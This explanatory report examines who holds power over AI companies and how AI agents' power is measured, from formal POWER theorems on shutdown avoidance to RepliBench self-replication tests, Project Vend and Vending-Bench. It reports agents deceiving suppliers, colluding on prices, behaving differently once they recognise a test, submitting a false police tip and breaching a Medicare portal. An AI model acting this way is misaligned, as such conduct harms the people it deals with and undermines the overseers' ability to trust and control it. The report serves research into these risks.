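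Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds the other special stock, a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. These include the election of the three directors, out of seven, that the trust does not choose. The share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so without losing this vote.

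Both bodies face limits. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, it follows the split in the public's votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies have often used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one election.

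The trust has a board majority only when all four of its seats are filled. In early October 2026 one was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust therefore had the right to choose a majority of the board, but the directors it had elected could not outvote the others. One of the four seats also requires an additional approval. Even with all four filled, the trust does not make the directors' decisions. As far as is publicly known, it has never used its right against the founders' wishes, so how much control it has in practice is unknown.

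Others may also be able to overrule the trust. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters. If both accounts are right, the public offering moved at least some of the power over the trust from investors to the founders and employees.

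### Shares of capital and shares of votes

The public can buy only Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. Class A shares, some of which the founders own, together have 49.9 percent of the general vote. According to the filing, Class A holders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. Their votes could decide a matter if the founders were deadlocked. Their shares also give them a claim on profits and can be sold.

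The table compares stock with votes at both companies. Zinner gives Amazon's and Google's holdings just after the offering. The other Anthropic percentages are rough calculations from share counts.

| Company | Holder | Share of the stock | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | About 26 percent | Appoints and removes all directors |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Microsoft | About 27 percent | Appoints no directors |
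| OpenAI, October 2025 | Employees and other investors | About 47 percent | Appoint no directors |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Amazon | 14.6 percent | No general vote |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Google | 13.4 percent | No general vote |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Seven co-founders | About 10 percent | 50.1 percent of the general vote, plus their Class A votes; can elect three of seven directors |
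| Anthropic, November 2026 | Buyers in the public offering | 6 or 7 percent | Part of the other 49.9 percent |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |

If the founders keep their pledge, their stake will fall to about 2 percent of the stock, but their special share will still carry 50.1 percent of the general vote.

An outsider's vote seems to have been worth little, since shares with and without a general vote sold for the same price. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, about 98 percent of them from the company and the rest from existing shareholders. At the same time, the company sold $26 billion of Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no general vote, to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip and memory companies, also at $83 a share. The comparison is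 imperfect because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, and the seven companies had business reasons to invest.

### Suppliers, staff and governments

Voting control does not give Anthropic its own supply of computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 the company had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. A filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, spread over the period to 2045, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About $70.7 billion is due within a year. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

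Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the cloud capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its customers have made far fewer commitments. Many can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

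If dependence is measured by what Anthropic would lose without a supplier, the supplier's power depends on how quickly Anthropic could replace it. Large bills alone do not give a supplier much power. Buying from several competing suppliers reduces Anthropic's dependence on each, but replacing one at short notice is expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost much more than capacity it had ordered years ahead, and on charges for matching employees' donations.

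Google would also hurt itself by cutting Anthropic off, because it would risk the $121.3 billion Anthropic has promised it and a stake worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price. Owning so much of Anthropic therefore makes Google's most damaging threat harder to believe.

Financing that a supplier has not yet paid gives it a more usable threat, because it can still withhold the money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Before the public offering, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google's purchase of $10 billion in stock counted towards that sum, so Google owned more of Anthropic but had only $10 billion left to withhold. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure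 Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders depend on their staff, as OpenAI's board did. A researcher who disagrees with them can leave for a rival, and the founders' votes cannot prevent it. Giving employees a special class of stock lets them object to some decisions without leaving. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the plan as giving employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

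Governments can pressure a company no matter who holds its votes. In early 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as with the government. Anthropic did not give way at the time, and in August, according to AllMind, a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation. Other litigation over the label reportedly continued into the autumn. The attorneys general had obtained much more from OpenAI, probably because OpenAI wanted something they could block.

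### Whether money sets the limits

On one reading, the size of an investment is a poor measure of control over these companies because legal rules prevent investors from converting money into votes. There is strong evidence for this in the choice of directors. Amazon and Google own 28 percent of Anthropic but choose none of its directors, while the trust can choose four without owning any of the company. The investors' skill or will has little to do with this, since they knew the terms when they invested and Amazon cannot cast votes that its shares do not carry.

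A second reading is that money still limits what the people with votes can do. Suppose the trust's directors wanted to delay a new model for six months because they thought it was unsafe. Anthropic would owe its suppliers about $35 billion over that time, and some customers might move to a rival with a better model. A director who knows this may never propose the delay, and investors would then have influenced the decision without asking for anything.

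For now, this limit is fairly loose. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the public offering, and Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the share sales. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs, the total of $248 billion would cover its compute commitments for about two and a half years. It can therefore afford a delay of several months. The investors who provided most of this money cannot vote against such a delay, so their money has given the directors more freedom to act against their wishes.

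The second reading is more convincing for longer-term decisions. Anthropic's directors could not permanently stop selling advanced AI and still pay the $830 billion that falls due after the first year. In its filing, Anthropic says that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

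## A formal measure of an AI agent's power

Some safety researchers think that a capable enough AI system will try to gather money, computing power and influence, whatever purpose the people who control the company choose for it. Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008 and called such tendencies "basic AI drives". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A system trying to cure cancer and one trying to make paperclips would both get further with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

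The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote in *New paper* (2015) that such drives tend to increase an agent's "general influence and freedom of action". An agent with many options has freedom of action, but its influence depends on how others respond to it. Researchers have made more progress in measuring freedom of action than influence.

They wanted a formal measure partly because the informal argument had convinced only some of their colleagues. Some critics expected intelligent systems to behave ethically, because cooperation and trade also help with most goals. Others thought such systems would leave people alone, because resources are plentiful elsewhere. A mathematical model makes it easier to see which assumptions lead to which conclusion.

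### Resources as a wider choice of actions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early formal model of an agent acting in a universe divided into regions. The resources the agent assigns to each region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

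Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan takes resources from that region if the agent can get more out of it than it uses up there, and if the gain lets the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources. The result also holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than anything at stake in the region.

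Their toy example is a universe made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about one region of four 0s and is indifferent to a second region of four bits. Using only the first region, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it instead burns all four bits in the second region, it can flip all four in the first and score 4, but this destroys any pattern that people in the second region valued.

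The model assumes that having more resources never harms an agent. In the model, resources can only widen the agent's choice of actions, and others respond to what it does but not to what it owns. This is a strong assumption, because merely owning something can count against an actor, as nuclear weapons do in Baldwin's example of choosing a UN secretary-general.

A fixed rule also determines the result of every action in every region, including how any people there respond to an offer of money. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model covers other agents only if the first agent can predict the results of dealing with them. They conclude that an agent will trade with people as long as it gains more from trade than from force, and they expect a much stronger system to gain more from force. The theorems don't establish that expectation, because the analyst has to supply the gains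 from each.

### The definition of POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, without using a separate list of resources. The paper calls its measure POWER.

The measure applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making one choice after another. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A reward function, R, represents a goal by giving every state a number. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value after one step and 0.81 after two.

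The POWER of an agent in state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and makes the best possible choices. This total includes R(s), the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent's choices can no longer affect it. E means the average over many reward functions, and so over many goals the agent might have.

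The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the total discounted reward into an average per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can get a reward of 0.5 at every future step. The discounted rewards are 0.45, 0.405 and so on, which add up to 4.5. Multiplying this total by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5, the reward at each step. The uncorrected total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In the simplest case, the agent can move straight to any one of k lasting outcomes and stay there. Suppose each outcome's value is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all k values are below a level x in that range is x^k, so the highest value averages k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine. Each new option adds less than the one before because the agent probably already has a good one.

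### A seller who refuses

Suppose the agent has one outcome of its own and enough coins to buy two more from another agent, B. If B sells, the agent can choose among three outcomes, and its POWER is 3/4 (ignoring the time the purchase takes). If B refuses, the agent has only its own outcome, and its POWER is 1/2. The agent has the same coins in both cases, so its POWER depends on whether B will sell, not just on how many resources it has.

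Dahl's measure, M, is the chance that B hands over the two outcomes if the agent offers coins, minus the chance that B does so if the agent offers nothing. The table compares the two measures for four versions of B.

| B's behaviour | POWER with the coins | POWER without the coins | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the outcomes only for coins | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Refuses every offer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
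| Gives them to anyone who asks | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Gives them to anyone who asks, but refuses if offered money | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1 |

In the first two rows, POWER and M rise and fall together. In the third, the agent has a POWER of 3/4 because B is generous, and the agent's coins have no effect on B. In the fourth, offering coins makes B refuse, so Dahl would say that the agent has negative power over B by that means. POWER is still 3/4 because it is calculated for an agent that makes the best choice, which here is not to offer coins.

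The difference between the second and third columns shows how much the coins help the agent achieve its own goals. They add 1/4 in the first row and nothing in the others. This difference is closer to Dahl's approach, since it compares what happens with and without something, but it still measures the agent's prospects rather than B's behaviour.

When POWER is 1/2, two outcomes are out of reach, but the figure does not show whether the agent could change B's refusal. The model treats B's responses as fixed, like walls and locked doors, though a real seller might charge more after noticing how badly the agent wants the goods. An analyst who knows that B would agree in return for a favour can add the favour to the agent's actions, which raises POWER to 3/4. But this requires already knowing how B would respond, which is what Dahl's measure is meant to determine.

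### The theorems and their conditions

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more POWER. One state has at least as many options as another if everything worth doing from the second is also possible from the first, once the labels of some states are swapped. "Tend to" means that, for any set of rewards, at least as many of the ways to reassign them among the states favour the state with more options as favour the other.

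A second theorem concerns the behaviour of agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which corresponds to a γ of 1. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, the agents' best choices tend to lead to the larger set.

The argument about shutdown follows from this. Suppose an agent can reach 100 lasting outcomes, each with a different reward, and one of them is being switched off for good. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 1% of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the outcomes, so an optimal agent would avoid it in the other 99%.

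Moving to a state with more POWER can be worse for the agent's actual goal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second path is better for two thirds of goals, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the one outcome available only on the first path.

The theorems apply to agents that can see the complete state of a finite world and always act optimally. Real systems rarely meet either condition, and Turner and colleagues warn that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

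An appendix to the paper partly relaxes the assumption of optimal choices. Under the main definition, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers would win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best plan the agent knows. Suppose there are five lasting outcomes, with values drawn as before. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the outcomes has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. This version treats skill as part of an actor's power, as Baldwin does.

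### Objections to applying the theorems to trained systems

Turner later became one of the critics. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theory, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust a model's parameters. The trained model may never try to maximize reward, so a theorem about agents that do may not apply to it.

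*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the earlier result beyond optimal behaviour to a range of ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices shaped by learning. The more general result depends on the process being retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward used in training, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If one outcome leaves an agent switched off and 99 leave it running, and new settings can steer the process to any of them equally easily, most settings will leave it running, though the result doesn't show which setting a developer will choose.

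Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about reassigning rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less will shut down, even though most reassignments of those values would lead it to do something else. The reassignments matter only if training might easily have produced one of them instead. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this when they noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems are therefore a good reason not to assume that an arbitrary goal is harmless, but they can't give the probability that a particular trained system will resist shutdown.

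Another of Thorstad's objections applies to the measure itself. A designer could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, which would give the designer an easy way to make the agent harmless. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are so similar, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

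The same problem arises in the example with B. Suppose an analyst splits the agent's own outcome into three versions that differ only in the colour of their wrapping paper, and gives each an independent random value. POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the same increase as if B had agreed to sell. The analyst can avoid this by giving similar outcomes similar values, but then has to decide which differences matter. Singer's team had to make a comparable choice about what to count and how to weight it.

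Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, which people often conflate. Someone who could use more money may still refuse to rob a bank because they also care about other people and the law. This objection affects the theorems less than the conclusions people draw from them, since a reward function can include a dislike of robbery. But even an agent that likes to keep its options open need not want so much control that it would permanently disempower humanity.

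Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence claim. He concludes that it contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because analysts can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. One option might bring money and another a loyal ally, and which one gives more power depends on what the agent wants to do. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal.

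### Measures for several agents

Researchers have also defined a player's POWER in games with several players, as the average, over its possible goals, of the best result it could get while the others keep to their current strategies. An analyst can use this version to compare the agent with B and to see how the agent's position changes if B starts selling, though each calculation holds the other players' strategies fixed.

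Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, study how much one agent can affect another in teams of AI agents trained to earn as much reward as possible on a shared task. Such training can concentrate power, so that the failure or ill intent of a single agent ruins the result for everyone. For example, a team of robots might work fastest if one of them carries all the parts, but everything stops if that robot breaks down. Li and Dennis propose adding a penalty for concentrated power during training. Their approach is closer to Dahl's than POWER is because it concerns one agent's effect on others, but it measures the effect on their rewards instead of their decisions.

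### Measures of human power

If power helps with many goals, a developer could also build an AI system to increase people's power without knowing what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure for this purpose:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the chance that a person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

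If the buyer in the earlier example is a person, the measure is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when B is certain to sell, and 0 bits when B refuses. If B sells half the time, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and log₂ 1.5 is about 0.58 bits. Like POWER, this measure depends on B's decision but doesn't show whether the buyer can influence that decision.

Unlike the main version of POWER, this measure allows for human mistakes. Having more options can reduce a person's power if it leads them to choose the wrong ones. With one plausible setting for how carefully people choose, power peaks at 1.09 bits with about six options and falls to 0.65 bits with 20.

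Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a simulated world in which a locked door blocked a person's way. They trained a robot only to increase the person's power, treating every open square as a possible goal of the person's. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This is a good demonstration, but the world had only one person, one robot and a few squares.

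Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power with a formula that gives more weight to those who have least. If two people have 1 bit each, the total is −(1/2 + 1/2), or −1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, leaving 0 bits, that person alone contributes −1, and the total is below −1 however much power the other gains.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the measure from a list of axioms and works out what a robot that followed it would do. The robot would often ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose the power that its help gives them. It might also mislead people about each other if this helped them achieve more of their goals. The last two results may worry safety researchers,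 since the robot would be resisting or deceiving the people whose power it was supposed to increase.

The paper also states that it does not study people's ability to influence other people's power. An employer who can dismiss a worker would score higher only to the extent that this helps the employer achieve possible goals. The measure does not separately count what the employer can make the worker do.

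### Potential influence, revealed goals and attained goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares that approach with an older measure called empowerment. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could transmit to future events. When chance plays no part, it depends on how many different courses of events the person could bring about, whether or not they are useful.

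In one example, a person has four possible goals, three turns, and one of two control panels. The first panel has seven switches that don't help with any of the goals. On each turn the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, possible sequences and 9 bits of empowerment. The second panel lets the person reach any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or none at all, which makes 13 possibilities and only 3.7 bits. A robot built to maximize empowerment would therefore choose the first panel, even though only the second helps the person reach a goal.

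Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. It can be high even when the person always fails. Suppose a panel has two buttons, and each produces its intended result 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. If someone swaps the wires, each button produces the other's result. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

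The three quantities also differ in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and looked for the best state for the person. The best state was the same under empowerment and goal revelation only 58 percent of the time. None of the three quantities measures how much control the person exerted. Empowerment concerns what someone could bring about, and attainment is the chance of success if they tried, so both are closer to potential power than to achieved control.

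They suggest that a developer could use records of how people use an AI assistant to estimate how often users achieve their goals, and how often the same results would have satisfied a goal picked at random. The gap between these two rates gives a minimum for goal revelation, which the developer could track over time for signs that users are losing power. But the developer would need to know what each user was trying to do, and a large gap could also mean that users achieve their goals less often than chance.

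## AI agents given money and access

Companies now give AI agents budgets, email accounts and control of software, and evaluators want to know how much power this gives the agents. They can't calculate POWER for a real agent because nobody can list every state the world could be in, so they mostly count what an agent has or test what it could get.

Resource-based measures of an AI agent's power count four main kinds of resource. Funds include cash, cryptocurrency and credit. Accounts let an agent act under a name, for example to send email or rent a server. Computing capacity limits how many copies of an agent can run and how fast they work. Permissions determine which files the agent can read or change, and which actions need a person's approval. An agent keeps most of these resources only as long as someone else allows it, since a bank can freeze an account and a cloud company can shut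 down a server.

### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether an agent could copy itself across the internet and keep running without human control. A copy needs a computer to run on and money to pay for it, so much of the test is about acquiring resources. AISI's *RepliBench*, a post from April 2025, describes 20 evaluations, each containing several tasks, in four areas.

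| Area | Example task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a model's parameters | Copy them from a protected server | Weak against realistic defences |
| Obtaining money and computing capacity | Open an account with a cloud company | Strong, but every model failed the identity check |
| Installing copies | Set up a copy that can set up another | Weak |
| Persistence | Run a network of machines | Weak |

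AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could. The best of the seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. A model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded, so one with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass 65 percent of the time. This scoring is fair if an agent can keep trying unnoticed, but too lenient if a bank would lock the account after one failure.

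AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The report, dated December 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), found no evidence that models had spontaneously tried to replicate themselves.

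Models have improved since then. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests.

### Separate tasks and lasting control

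RepliBench gives stronger evidence that an agent can't replicate itself than that it can. An agent that fails a necessary step probably can't complete the whole process, but AISI does not claim that passing every step means an agent can complete it.

Suppose replication takes four steps and an agent has a 60 percent chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, it completes all four 13 percent of the time. An agent that can retry failed steps will do better, and one that has to stay hidden will probably do worse.

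Keeping control is also different from gaining it, because other people respond. If a hosting company has a 10 percent chance each week of finding and removing a copy, that copy has about a 6 percent chance of lasting half a year. With ten copies, the chance that at least one lasts is nearly 50 percent if the company has to find each separately, but practically zero if finding any one reveals the rest. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of lasting control unless the evaluator also knows how defenders would search. AISI listed complete tests against realistic security as future work.

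People can also help an agent do things it can't do alone. All the models failed AISI's identity check, which would have kept them out of ordinary banking unless a person helped. However, some models persuaded simulated people to give them money. An agent that can recruit a helper may not need to pass the check, so its score on that task alone could understate what it can do.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, defined as a balance below zero.

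The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes, talk to customers on the messaging service Slack and change prices at the checkout. Its email reached only Andon Labs, whose staff acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shelves. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and that Claudius made too many mistakes for the company to hire it.

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase with two newer models, Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse supplier websites and collect payment before ordering. It still had no access to a payment system for purchases, so a person had to approve them. The table lists failures from both phases.

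| Phase | Failure | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| One | Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | Skill |
| One | Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | Skill |
| One | Ignored an offer of $100 for six soft drinks that cost $15 online | Skill |
| One | Charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it free | Customers had a better option, and the agent ignored it |
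| One | Gave discount codes and free goods to people who asked | Pressure from customers |
| Two | Agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids | A customer's proposal, and ignorance of the law |
| Two | Announced that an employee had been elected chief executive | A customer's false claim about a vote |

The failures caused by customers also involved a lack of skill, since an experienced shopkeeper would have refused most of the discounts. But how much money Claudius lost through this weakness depended on who the customers were. Anthropic found that by the second phase, Claudius dealt well with people acting in good faith but was still easy for mischievous colleagues to exploit.

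The shop lost money in far fewer weeks during the second phase. Anthropic attributes much of this to a rule requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop had become better at conversion, which means turning resources into results. It is hard to say how much the newer models contributed, because the tools and instructions also changed and staff had grown tired of demanding discounts.

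A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom had a worse result. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Its budget and tools did not protect it from reporters who were trying to get things for free.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, in which every model starts with the same money and permissions. In the original Vending-Bench, even the best models had runs that collapsed. The Decoder reports that a model might act as if an order had arrived when it had not, then get stuck in a loop and rarely recover.

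In the current version, a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees. Epoch AI says this version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over several runs.

The table combines results from two Andon Labs sources, the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

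| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |

Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with about $8,000, and by September the best result was nearly double that. Each model started with $500 and the same tools, so a count of resources at the start would have rated them equal. Their results differ because some models used the money and tools better than others.

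Newer models do not always do better, however. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test might earn more or less in a real business, so its score is a poor guide to what it would earn there.

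Andon Labs also had three models run machines at the same location. Their average balances were lower than when each ran alone.

| Model | Alone | With competitors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25 percent |

How much an agent can earn therefore depends on its competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which the agents emailed each other to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

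Some of the money in these simulations came from deceiving suppliers, and the final balance does not separate it from other earnings. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and denied terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real supplier could sue, demand payment in advance or warn others, so the same tactics might earn much less outside the simulations.

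### The Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach

Two incidents in 2026 show that an agent can have more or less power than its permissions suggest. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in a form, suggesting that it might have information about a killing.

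The tip was marked as spam. The agent had the same access to the police as any member of the public, but there is no sign that its tip affected the investigation. A more believable tip might have wasted detectives' time, so this outcome does not show that such access is harmless.

The incident had more effect once people learned of it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The department objected to the delay. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding several such incidents. The agent's actions helped change its developer's behaviour, though nothing suggests that it was trying to.

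In Australia, an OpenAI agent accessed information without permission. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) says the agent was working on a health research task in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files. An evaluator who listed only the permissions the agent had been given would have missed its access to the non-public files.

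Reaching the files was different from influencing the people who ran the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government did not learn of the breach from OpenAI until September, which Albanese said was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

### A relational evaluation of an agent

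An evaluator could adapt the Sprouts' policy-contingency framework to agents and record four things:

- **The target**, meaning the person, organization or other agent whose behaviour might change.
- **The change sought**, stated before the test, with a deadline and any limits on what the agent may do.
- **The result with and without the agent**, over enough trials to separate its effect from chance.
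- **Reversibility**, meaning who could undo the change, how soon they would notice it, and what undoing it would cost.

AISI already makes the third comparison when it studies how much AI helps people. In one study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for a biology procedure. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for those using AI models than for those with only the internet.

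The method can also be applied to Project Vend. In its second phase, Anthropic added an agent called Seymour Cash to manage Claudius, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. The target was Claudius, which was meant to treat customers less leniently. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved.

But Cash also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which reduced the shop's revenue. The next table applies these changes to invented weekly amounts.

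| | Before Cash | After Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $50 | $10 |
| Free items | $20 | $10 |
| Refunds | $10 | $30 |
| Store credits | $10 | $20 |
| **Total given away** | **$90** | **$70** |

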